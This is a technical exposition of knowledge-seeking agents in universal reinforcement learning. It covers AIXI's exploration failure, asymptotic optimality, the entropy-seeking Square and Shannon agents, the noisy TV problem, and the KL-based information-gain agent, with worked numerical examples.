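# Knowledge-seeking agents and exploration by information gain in universal reinforcement learning

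## Agents, environments and Bayesian belief

A knowledge-seeking agent is an idealized decision-maker that acts to find out which world it is in. In reinforcement learning, the usual model of an artificial agent, the agent acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. A knowledge-seeking agent instead ignores reward and ranks actions by how much it expects to learn from them, so it would open an unlabelled box just because it cannot yet predict the contents.

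The idea comes from universal reinforcement learning, a branch of theory that assumes as little as possible about the environment and mostly ignores how much computation an agent needs. Its central model is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI maximizes expected reward while considering every hypothesis about the world that a computer program could express. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, found two faults with it. AIXI needs rewards from outside, in practice from a "teacher" who sets its tasks, so Orseau concluded that it is not fully autonomous. It may also stop exploring too soon and settle into suboptimal behaviour.

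The second fault arises because a reward seeker must choose at every step between using what it already knows (exploitation) and trying something that might turn out better (exploration). In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau pointed out that for a knowledge seeker "exploration is exploitation", so it faces no such trade-off. The trade-off disappears only because the goal has changed, and a pure knowledge seeker will not mow a lawn or win at chess unless doing so is informative.

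### Histories, policies and environments

Time runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and, where there is one, a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Everything that has happened before step $t$ makes up the history:

$$h_{<t} = a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$$

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ of each action after each possible history. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ of each percept after a history and the agent's latest action. The true environment, $\mu$, is the one the agent is actually in. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history, and $\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu$ denotes an average over the histories that $\pi$ produces in $\nu$.

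These definitions are much looser than those used in most of the field, which usually assumes a Markov decision process, where the next percept depends only on the last observation and action. Theorists often also assume that the process is ergodic, meaning that the agent can always return to any situation it has left. Here the environment may depend on the whole past, may change its behaviour at any time, never restarts, and may contain traps, which are regions the agent cannot leave. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a simple example of an odd environment. Its observations are always empty, and the reward is 1 if the agent's action is the word "prime" or "composite" and correctly describes the number of the current step, and 0 otherwise.

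The remaining strong assumption is that the agent sits outside the environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, remarks that this is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but often false for an agent in the real world, whose computer is part of that world.

### Belief

The agent does not know $\mu$. It starts with a model class $\mathcal{M}$, a countable set of environments that it considers possible, and a prior $w$, which gives each environment $\nu$ in $\mathcal{M}$ a positive starting probability $w(\nu)$. The theory assumes that $\mu$ is in $\mathcal{M}$. This is a strong assumption if $\mathcal{M}$ is small, but a mild one if $\mathcal{M}$ contains every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Leike supports the assumption for this larger class by noting that the current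 theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are both computable.

To predict the next percept the agent averages the predictions of all environments in the class, each weighted by its current probability. This average is the mixture, $\xi$:

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

The weights $w(\nu \mid h_{<t})$ are the agent's posterior, its beliefs in the light of the history so far. After each percept Bayes' rule revises them:

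$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t+1}) = w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}$$

An environment gains weight when it assigned the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it assigned a lower one. Suppose two environments each have weight 1/2, and the agent receives a percept to which the first assigned probability 0.8 and the second 0.2. The mixture assigned it 0.5, so the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. If an environment is deterministic, a single wrong prediction permanently reduces its weight to zero. A stochastic environment can keep a positive weight after any number of unlikely percepts, though the weight shrinks with each one.

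Two quantities from information theory measure what such beliefs contain. The entropy of a probability distribution $p$ is its average surprise:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

With logarithms in base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, and a certainty has 0. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution $p$ is from another, $q$:

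$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ agree. The order matters, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The divergence of the fair coin from the biased one is about 0.74 bits, while that of the biased coin from the fair one is about 0.53. The divergence becomes infinite if $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows. Information gain, which one kind of knowledge-seeking agent maximizes, is the KL divergence of the agent's beliefs after some new percepts from its beliefs before them.

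### Value and AIXI

A reward seeker needs a way to compare streams of reward that never end. A discount function supplies it by giving the reward at step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k$, with weights that add up to a finite total. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, from a given history onward, is the expected discounted reward still to come:

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k$$

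Dividing by $\Gamma_t$, the remaining discount weight, keeps every value between 0 and 1. Without this division, all values would shrink to zero over time, and statements about the long run would be trivial. The optimal value $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy can reach in $\nu$ from the history $h_{<t}$.

Discounting also determines how far ahead the agent has reason to look. Its effective horizon is the number of steps after which at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight is left:

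$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\}$$

Under geometric discounting, where $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$ with constant $\gamma < 1$, the horizon is the same at every age. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 99 percent of the weight lies within the next 44 steps. Other discount functions give a horizon that lengthens with age. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, wanted to allow for these, partly because people generally become less short-sighted as they age. The horizon matters for exploration because a discovery may require a long unbroken run of unfamiliar actions, and an agent that stops partway learns nothing from it.

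The one thing still missing is a prior. AIXI's prior rests on Kolmogorov complexity: $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$ on some fixed universal computer. Each environment receives a weight proportional to

$$2^{-K(\nu)}$$

so every extra bit of program length halves the weight, and an environment whose description is ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less probable. The numbers have a concrete reading. If coin flips supply the computer's program, a particular program of $n$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-n}$. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presents this kind of prior as a formal version of Occam's razor, tempered by Epicurus' principle that one should keep every explanation consistent with the evidence. The choice of computer affects the weights, and $K$ itself is incomputable, so AIXI is a mathematical ideal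 that no machine can run exactly.

AIXI is then the agent that maximizes expected reward under the mixture with this prior:

$$\pi^*_\xi = \arg\max_\pi V^\pi_\xi, \qquad V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$$

The second equation rates a plan by averaging the reward it would bring in each possible world, weighted by how probable the agent thinks that world is. An agent that chooses plans this way is Bayes-optimal for its prior, whatever that prior is. When planning, it can foresee that a certain percept would change its beliefs and therefore its later actions, so it explores whenever it expects the information to bring more reward than exploring loses. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter observe in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that knowledge-seeking agents work the same way and differ from the reward-seeking Bayesian agent only in the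 quantity that replaces $r_k$.

### Why a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

AIXI weighs every possible world and plans perfectly, so it explores as much as is optimal according to its own beliefs. Although Hutter expected AIXI to be universally optimal, this amount of exploration can be far too little to discover the truth.

Cohen and colleagues show this with a simple example. The agent has two actions. The safe one always gives a reward of 1/2. The risky one either gives 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. Steps count from 0 and the discount is geometric with $\gamma=0.9$. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the world in which the risky action never gives a reward, and probability $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to the world in which it starts giving rewards at step $i$. These latter probabilities are 1/4, 1/12, 1/24 and so on, and they sum to the remaining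 1/2.

Playing safe forever has a value of 0.5. Compare a policy that tries the risky action once, at step 0. With probability 1/4 it pays at once, and the agent can go on collecting 1 at every step, for a value of 1. With probability 3/4 it pays nothing, and the agent returns to the safe action one step late, for a value of $0.9\times0.5=0.45$. The average is

$$0.25\times 1 + 0.75\times 0.45 = 0.5875$$

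so a Bayes-optimal agent will not play safe from start to finish. Early in its life it must explore.

Now suppose that the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and receives 0. That rules out every world in which the action pays from step 100 or earlier. Of the worlds that remain, the one in which it never pays now has probability 102/103, and all the others share 1/103. Let the agent consider one more trial at any later step. In the pessimistic world the trial costs it a step and leaves at most 0.45. In the remaining worlds, being as generous as possible, it earns the maximum of 1. The value of trying is therefore no more than

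$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455$$

which is less than the 0.5 from playing safe. Waiting does not help, because the safe action pays 1/2 in every world and so tells the agent nothing. Its beliefs stay exactly where they were, and the same sum comes out against exploring at every later step. If the risky action in fact starts to pay at step 500, the agent will earn 1/2 forever when it could be earning 1. The late date is not essential to the example either. The same bound falls below 0.5 after a failure at any step from 9 onward.

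The problem is not limited to the toy prior. Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayes-optimal agent escapes it when the agent's class contains all computable environments, and Leike gives a version of the proof. The argument uses an environment where a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 and an exploratory action leads into a corridor of zero rewards, long enough to fill nearly all of the agent's effective horizon. If the agent entered the corridor infinitely often, the true value of its policy at those moments would approach 0. The agent's estimate of that value would also approach 0, because a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth. But a Bayes-optimal agent's estimate can't fall below $w(\mu)/2$, because the agent always gives this environment at least its prior weight $w(\mu)$, and playing safe there would yield 1/2. So the agent enters the corridor only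 finitely often. Another computable environment matches the first until the agent has stopped exploring, and then makes the exploratory action worth the full reward. In that environment, the agent stays exactly 1/2 short of the optimum at every later step. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

The agent learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, but nothing makes it learn what would happen if it acted differently. Orseau et al. (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, proved that a knowledge-seeking agent that maximizes expected information gain learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take.

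### Weak and strong asymptotic optimality

The claim that AIXI explores too little needs a standard that does not depend on AIXI's own prior. Leike considers the obvious candidates, most of which fail. No agent can follow the best policy from the first step in every environment, since it has to learn which environment it is in. Pareto optimality requires only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is too weak, because every policy satisfies it in the class of all computable environments. Bayes optimality is relative to a prior, and a bad prior can make a Bayes-optimal agent behave badly. Requiring the agent's total reward to keep pace with that of the best policy in hindsight also fails, because a single irreversible mistake early on can make this impossible. That leaves asymptotic optimality, which concerns only how the agent performs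 in the long run.

Lattimore and Hutter defined two versions. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall from the optimal value goes to zero, with probability 1, in every environment $\mu$ of the class:

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the shortfall, averaged over time, goes to zero with probability 1 in every environment of the class:

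$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<k}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<k})\right] \to 0$$

In both cases, the policy generates the history by acting in $\mu$. The strong version implies the weak one. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends making them tends to zero.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference between strong and weak optimality with a two-armed bandit, a pair of slot machines with fixed odds. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and arm 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/3, so the best policy always pulls arm 1 and has a value of 2/3. Strong optimality requires the probability of pulling arm 1 to approach 1, while weak optimality requires only that the fraction of pulls that go to arm 1 approach 1. An agent that pulls arm 1 except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it checks arm 0, makes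 20 checks in its first million steps. The share of steps spent on checks keeps falling toward zero, so the agent is weakly optimal in this environment. It is not strongly optimal, because its value drops below the optimum by at least $(1-\gamma)/3$ at each check, which is about 0.033 for $\gamma=0.9$, and the checks never end.

The strong standard is hard to meet for a reason similar to the argument against AIXI. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy meets it across all computable environments when the discount function is computable. Suppose the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down", meaning runs that cover about a quarter of the remaining discount weight. A second environment is identical until that time, but from then on one long run of "down" makes every further "down" give a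 reward of 1. The policy behaves the same way in both environments, so it never makes that run, and its value stays at or below 1/2 when at least 3/4 is achievable. Leike stresses that the theorem covers only deterministic policies. An agent that explores at random times can avoid this failure.

Both definitions have a loophole because they compare the agent's value with $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$, the best that any policy could achieve from the agent's actual history, including its mistakes. If the agent enters a trap where every action gives zero reward forever, its value and the best possible value are both 0 from then on, so the shortfall vanishes. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that deliberately led itself into an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal by their definitions, and they regard this as an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning in environments where mistakes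 can be irreversible. The loophole matters in practice because Cohen and colleagues proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent that explores enough to meet either standard will end up destroyed or incapacitated.

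## Entropy-seeking agents for deterministic worlds

AIXI stops exploring when it estimates that the familiar action will yield more reward than another trial of the unfamiliar one. In 2011 Orseau proposed an agent that keeps AIXI's way of planning but drops the reward, and a journal version followed in 2014. Orseau placed it "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". Solomonoff induction uses the same simplicity-weighted prior as AIXI to predict a stream of data, but takes no actions. The knowledge-seeking agent does act, as AIXI does, but chooses its actions only for the information they reveal.

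### Utility in place of reward

The numbers AIXI adds up when planning can come from any function $u$ that assigns a number to each history; they don't have to be rewards. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis that includes working versions of these agents for a web browser, calls an agent of this general kind a utility agent.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, write the planning rule as a pair of equations. With $k$ for the number of steps in the history $h$, and $c(t,k)$ for the weight that an agent at step $t$ gives to utility at step $k$, they are:

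$$V_t(ha)=\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid ha)\,V_t(hae), \qquad V_t(h)=c(t,k)\,u(h)+\max_{a}V_t(ha)$$

The left equation defines the value of an action as an average over the percepts that might follow it. The right one defines the value of a history as its weighted utility plus the value of the best next action. The horizon function $c$ must either become zero after some point or shrink fast enough to keep the sums finite.

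Orseau's agent comes in two versions, which differ in their utility:

$$u_{\text{Square}}(h)=-\xi(h), \qquad u_{\text{Shannon}}(h)=-\log_2\xi(h)$$

Here $\xi(h)$ is the mixture's prior probability of all the percepts in $h$, given the actions in $h$. Both utilities rise as the history becomes less probable, so both agents seek percepts they do not expect. Ring and Orseau contrast these agents with a prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation. The prediction-seeking agent would do best in a world where nothing ever happens, which would be worthless to a knowledge-seeking agent.

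### Why surprise is knowledge in a deterministic world

It is not obvious that an agent that chases improbable percepts will learn anything. It will if every environment in its class is deterministic. Such an environment answers a given history and action with one particular percept, so it gives any history a probability of either 1 or 0. The mixture probability of a history is then the total prior weight of the environments that have predicted every percept correctly:

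$$\xi(h)=\sum_{\nu\ \text{consistent with}\ h} w(\nu)$$

An improbable history is therefore one that has ruled out most of the prior. Each surviving environment $\nu$ now has posterior probability $w(\nu)/\xi(h)$. Suppose the true environment $\mu$ started with a weight of 1/1000. A history with probability 1/100 raises its posterior to 1/10, and a history with probability 1/1000 raises it to 1, with every other environment ruled out. The history's probability can't fall below 1/1000, because $\mu$ is consistent with every percept the agent receives.

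Leike notes that in deterministic classes the entropy-seeking agent and the agent that maximizes expected information gain have the same value function. This is because observing a history $h$ multiplies the probability of every environment consistent with it by the same factor, $1/\xi(h)$. The KL divergence of the new beliefs from the original ones is the average logarithm of that factor, which is $-\log_2\xi(h)$.

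The example of the safe and the risky action shows what Orseau meant by saying that exploration is exploitation. All the worlds in it are deterministic. Once the risky action had failed at step 100, the Bayes-optimal reward seeker played safe forever. A Shannon agent in the same position that looks one step ahead values the safe action at exactly 0 bits, since its result is certain. The risky action would start to succeed at step 101 with a probability of about 1 in 10,600, so the agent values it at about 0.0014 bits. Because this is more than 0, the agent tries the risky action again, and keeps trying it until it succeeds at step 500 and reveals which world this is.

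The knowledge seeker gives up nothing by exploring, because a percept it can already predict has no value to it. After step 500, it also has no reason to keep choosing the action that gives a reward of 1.

### When knowledge counts

A reward seeker adds up rewards over many steps because each one is a separate gain. Knowledge, however, accumulates, so the value of $\xi(h)$ at a late step already reflects every environment that the agent ruled out earlier. Ring and Orseau therefore give weight 1 to the step exactly $m$ steps ahead and weight 0 to every other step, so their agent tries to know as much as possible at that one step.

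Whether the agent counts its total knowledge at every step or only at the last one can change which plan it chooses. Suppose it looks three steps ahead and has two plans. The first gains 1 bit at the first step and nothing afterwards, and the second gains nothing for two steps and then 2 bits at the third. If the agent counted at every step, the first plan would score $1+1+1=3$ and the second $0+0+2=2$, so it would choose the plan that leaves it knowing less. If it counted only at the last step, the plans would score 1 and 2, and it would choose the second.

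*AIXIjs* instead defines the utilities for each percept, as $-\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ and $-\log_2\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$, and sums them with a discount. For the Shannon measure, only the discount makes a difference, because logarithms turn products into sums and the surprises of the single percepts therefore add up to the surprise of the whole history. The square measure does not add up this way. With four equally probable worlds and two undiscounted steps, an observation that separates all four at once scores $-1/4$, and the predictable percept after it scores $-1$, for a total of $-1.25$. Two observations that each halve the set of worlds score $-1/2$ each, for a total of $-1$. An agent that maximizes this sum therefore prefers the slower method, although both give it the same knowledge.

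### The square measure against the Shannon measure

Even when both agents count knowledge at the same single date, they can disagree about which experiment to run. Suppose action A splits the remaining worlds into two groups of equal weight that predict different percepts. Action B splits them into one group with 72 percent of the weight and eight groups with 3.5 percent each.

| | Action A | Action B |
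|---|---|---|
| Share of the weight that survives | 50% | 72%, or 3.5% |
| Sum of squares | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Entropy | 1.00 bit | 1.70 bits |

The Square agent maximizes minus the sum of squares, so it chooses A. The Shannon agent maximizes entropy and chooses B.

The sum of squares is the share of the weight that the agent expects to be left with. A group with a share $p$ of the weight turns out to be right with probability $p$, and in that case a share $p$ survives, so each group adds $p\times p$ to the expected share. Action A always leaves half of the weight. Action B usually leaves 72 percent and occasionally leaves 3.5 percent, which is more than half on average.

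Shannon entropy instead measures the average number of times an action halves the weight. Action A always halves it exactly once. Action B has a 72 percent chance of achieving less than half a halving (0.47 bits) and a 28 percent chance of achieving almost five (4.84 bits), so its average is higher. The Square agent places nearly the same value on a lucky result that leaves 3.5 percent of the weight as on one that leaves 0.1 percent, because both remove nearly all of it, but the Shannon agent values the smaller remainder about twice as much.

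The Shannon agent gets more reward from a percept the less probable it was, and *AIXIjs* remarks that the agent "loves rare events, and the rarer the better". But a single rare percept has little influence on the agent's plans, because its reward is weighted by its probability. A percept with a probability of one in a million yields about 20 bits if it occurs, but adds only about 0.00002 bits to the expected value of an action that might produce it.

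The Shannon utility can be arbitrarily large, which causes trouble in practice, whereas the square utility always lies between $-1$ and 0. The approximate planner that Aslanides and colleagues used needs the range of possible utilities to scale its estimates, so they had to choose an arbitrary upper limit for the Shannon agent. There is still a stronger case for the Shannon utility as a measure of knowledge, because its bits add up over successive observations and, in a deterministic class, equal the information gain.

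### The optimality theorem

Orseau proved that the knowledge-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, state the result for all deterministic computable environments, and *AIXIjs* gives it for both the Square and the Shannon agent. Value here means knowledge. The agent's shortfall goes to zero relative to a planner that already knows $\mu$, and so knows what every action will lead to, but is still scored by the surprise that its percepts would cause a learner with the agent's prior. This does not contradict the proof that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, because that proof concerns reward.

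The main idea is easiest to follow with a simple horizon function. Let the agent have a fixed series of planning dates, never more than $m$ steps apart, and let only its knowledge at the next date count. As the history grows, $\xi(h)$ can only fall, and it can't fall below $w(\mu)$, so it settles at some positive limit. Late in the agent's life it must therefore be almost certain what it will see before the next date if it follows its own plan. With finitely many percepts and at most $m$ steps there are only finitely many sequences it could see, so the expected entropy of its plan goes to zero. (The limit on $m$ matters here for the Shannon agent. A very small chance of error can still carry a lot of entropy if it is spread over enough sequences.)

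Now suppose that, infinitely often, some other plan would lead in $\mu$ to percepts whose mixture probability is at most $1-\varepsilon$. That probability is also at least $w(\mu)$, because $\mu$ predicts these percepts and the agent's belief in $\mu$ never falls below $w(\mu)$. The other plan's expected entropy therefore has a fixed positive minimum. If $w(\mu)$ is 1/100 and $\varepsilon$ is 1/10, for example, the minimum is about 0.08 bits. The agent always follows the plan with the highest expected entropy, so its own plan would have at least this much each time, which contradicts the fact that the expected entropy of its own plan goes to zero. So from some time on, no such plan exists, and even the planner that knows $\mu$ could gain almost nothing before the next date. The argument for the Square agent is the same, with the expected surviving weight in place of entropy.

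The agent may not have identified $\mu$ by then. It may not have ruled out environments that differ from $\mu$ only beyond the horizon or only in places it can no longer reach.

A badly chosen horizon can stop the agent from ever learning which world it is in. Suppose there are two possible worlds that differ only in what a closed box contains, and waiting reveals nothing. The agent maximizes the information it will have two actions from now, so its horizon moves forward one step each time it acts. The agent gains 1 bit by the horizon whether it opens the box now or at the next step, so the two plans tie. If it breaks ties in favour of waiting, it faces the same tie at every step and never opens the box. Keeping each horizon fixed until the agent reaches it prevents this, because the agent eventually gets its last chance to open the box in time. In a richer class of worlds, there is usually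 more to learn after opening the box, which gives the agent a reason to open it early.

### Probabilities that do not add up to 1

The argument so far assumes that the mixture is a proper probability distribution. AIXI's usual mixture is only a semimeasure, which means the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. The missing part is the probability that no percept comes at all. It arises because the mixture's class includes programs that stop producing output at some point, and no general method can identify all of them in advance.

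Leike gives an example with two worlds in which the missing probability leads the Shannon agent astray. Each world starts with a weight of 1/2, and the agent cares only about the next percept. After action $\alpha$, one world returns the percept 0 with probability 0.1, the other returns the percept 1 with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing comes and the interaction ends. After action $\beta$, both worlds return 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise nothing. Only $\alpha$ can tell the worlds apart. The mixture gives each of the two percepts after $\alpha$ a probability of 0.05, and the values of the two actions are

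$$V(\alpha)=-2\times0.05\log_2 0.05\approx0.432, \qquad V(\beta)=-0.5\log_2 0.5=0.5$$

The agent chooses $\beta$ and learns nothing about which world it is in. A 0 after $\beta$ seems surprising only because it might not have come at all.

Here $\alpha$ happens to score higher on the square measure, with $-0.005$ against $-0.25$, but for a bad reason. The Square agent loses no utility when a percept never arrives, so it would prefer any action that was almost sure to end the interaction over both of these.

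To fix this, Leike and Hutter normalize the mixture by dividing the probabilities of the possible next percepts by their sum. After $\alpha$, each of the two percepts then has probability 1/2 and is worth 1 bit, while after $\beta$ the percept 0 is certain and worth 0 bits. Normalizing never lowers the probability of a history, so the agent's predictions are at least as good as before.

### Noise

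No such adjustment helps when the world is random. The mixture can be unsure of the next percept because the agent does not know which environment it is in, or because the environments themselves are noisy. Only ignorance can make a percept improbable in a deterministic class, but noise can also do so in a stochastic class, and both utilities depend only on the percept's total improbability, whatever its source. An agent that is certain a screen shows random dots has nothing left to learn from it, but may still find each new picture extremely improbable and therefore valuable. *AIXIjs* points out that one sufficiently rich source of noise outweighs everything the agent could learn elsewhere. Orseau admitted in the 2013 interview for MIRI, an AI safety research institute, that the agent of 2011 "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

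The optimality proof fails at the same point. It needs $\xi(h)$ to stay above $w(\mu)$, which holds only if $\mu$ assigns the actual history a probability of 1. If $\mu$ is noisy, that probability shrinks with every random percept, and $\xi(h)$ can fall toward zero for as long as the agent keeps observing. The agent then does very well by its own standard, which no longer measures knowledge.

Restricting the agent to deterministic environments also doesn't help if the real world is random. Each random percept rules out some of the remaining environments, but no environment in the agent's class fits the noise indefinitely, and those that remain keep predicting different next percepts. The agent in effect treats the noise as the output of a very long program that it never finishes identifying.

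The same fault occurs in practical machine learning, where it is called the noisy TV problem. Many systems explore through intrinsic motivation, a bonus they give themselves for novelty or for errors in their predictions. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains the failure by separating epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it cannot. As the agent learns, its epistemic uncertainty shrinks but the noise stays unpredictable, so a bonus for novelty or error increasingly rewards watching the noise. The noisy television may be on from the start, or the agent may accidentally switch it on with a remote control. Orseau et al. designed the 2013 successor agent not to treat noise as information.

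## Expected information gain and why it ignores noise

The successor agent, KL-KSA, scores a percept by how far it moves the agent's beliefs about which environment is true. A random picture on a detuned television scores zero if every environment in the class gave it the same probability, because seeing it leaves their weights unchanged. Orseau et al. defined the agent for any countable class of stochastic environments and any prior over that class, so it covers the noisy environments in which the entropy-seeking agents fail.

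### What one percept is worth

Fix a history and an action and leave both out of the notation, so that $w(\nu)$ now stands for the agent's current belief in $\nu$. The information gain from the next percept $e$ is then

$$\mathrm{IG}(e)=\mathrm{KL}\big(w(\cdot\mid e)\,\|\,w(\cdot)\big)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid e)\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid e)}{w(\nu)}$$

If a percept moves the weights of two environments from 1/2 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the gain is $0.9\log_2 1.8+0.1\log_2 0.2$, or about 0.531 bits.

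The agent has to choose its action before it sees the percept, so it averages the gain over all possible percepts, with the mixture supplying their probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\mathrm{IG}]=\sum_e \xi(e)\,\mathrm{IG}(e)$$

A KL-KSA that looks one step ahead takes the action with the highest average.

Statisticians had this measure long before anyone applied it to artificial agents. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived it from Shannon's information theory to design experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". The statistician starts with a prior over some unknown quantity and picks the experiment they expect to give the most information about it. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber brought the idea to reinforcement learning in 1995, with an agent that explores non-deterministic environments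 for the information they yield. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), which compares several such built-in motivations, traces knowledge-seeking agents to that work and to Orseau et al. An agent's problem is harder than the statistician's because its actions also change the world, and therefore which experiments remain available. The 2013 agent faces this problem in its most general form, since its class can contain every stochastic environment that a computer can simulate.

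### Two identities

The definition seems to require the agent to work out its new beliefs for every percept that might come. Bayes' rule makes this unnecessary. Since $w(\nu\mid e)=w(\nu)\,\nu(e)/\xi(e)$, the ratio inside the logarithm equals $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$, and the product $\xi(e)\,w(\nu\mid e)$ equals $w(\nu)\,\nu(e)$. Substituting both gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\mathrm{IG}]=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_e \nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$$

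The expected gain is therefore the average divergence of each environment's prediction from the mixture's prediction, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to that environment. An action is informative to the extent that the environments' predictions of its result differ. Aslanides and colleagues credit this identity to Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis.

Splitting the logarithm into $\log_2\nu(e)-\log_2\xi(e)$ gives another form. The weighted predictions $w(\nu)\,\nu(e)$ add up to $\xi(e)$, so

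$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\mathrm{IG}]=\mathrm{Ent}(\xi)-\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu)$$

$\mathrm{Ent}(\xi)$ is the agent's total uncertainty about the next percept, which the Shannon agent maximizes. The sum after the minus sign is the noise, meaning the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the agent knew which environment it was in. According to Leike, this noise can come from randomness in the environment, randomness in the sensors, and errors in the models. The formula subtracts all three in the same way, provided that the predictions of the environments in the class account for them.

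In a deterministic class the subtracted term is zero, which is why KL-KSA and the Shannon agent agree there.

*Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) derives the same quantity for an agent with a prior over unknown parameters and identifies it as the mutual information between the environment and the next observation. Mutual information is symmetric, so the observation is expected to reveal as many bits about the environment as knowing the environment would reveal about the observation.

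### Noise against evidence

Suppose the agent gives weight 1/2 to each of two environments, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, and has two actions. "Flip" returns the results of three fair coin flips in both environments. "Test" returns a single binary digit, which is 1 with probability 0.9 in $\nu_1$ and 0.1 in $\nu_2$.

| | Flip | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the mixture's prediction | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the environments (noise) | 3 bits | 0.469 bits |
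| Expected information gain | 0 bits | 0.531 bits |

The Shannon agent chooses to flip. So does the Square agent, for which flipping scores $-1/8$ and testing $-1/2$. Because flipping leaves their beliefs unchanged, both agents face the same choice at every step, so they flip forever and never find out which environment they are in.

KL-KSA chooses to test. The first test moves its weights to 0.9 and 0.1, in one direction or the other, and another test is then worth 0.211 bits. Before the agent starts, it values a third test at 0.120 bits. The expected information from all possible tests adds up to at most 1 bit, the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs. Flipping is worth exactly 0 bits, so the agent keeps testing however little another test is worth.

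Lindley also showed that one can rank some pairs of experiments without specifying a prior. Testing and flipping are such a pair, because the agent learns nothing from flipping whatever it believes, but learns something from testing unless it is already certain.

A percept can be informative even when it leaves the agent less sure than before. Suppose that the first test returned 1, so the weights stand at 0.9 for $\nu_1$ and 0.1 for $\nu_2$, and the agent tests again. A 0 would bring the weights back to 1/2 each. The entropy of the agent's beliefs would rise by 0.531 bits, although the KL divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones is 0.737 bits. Some definitions of information gain use the fall in entropy instead of the KL divergence, and so give this percept a negative score. The choice makes no difference to an agent planning ahead, because the two averages are equal:

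| Result of another test | Probability | New weights | KL divergence | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.988 and 0.012 | 0.096 | 0.374 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.737 | −0.531 |
| Average | | | 0.211 | 0.211 |

Three other quantities in the study of curiosity are easy to confuse with information gain:

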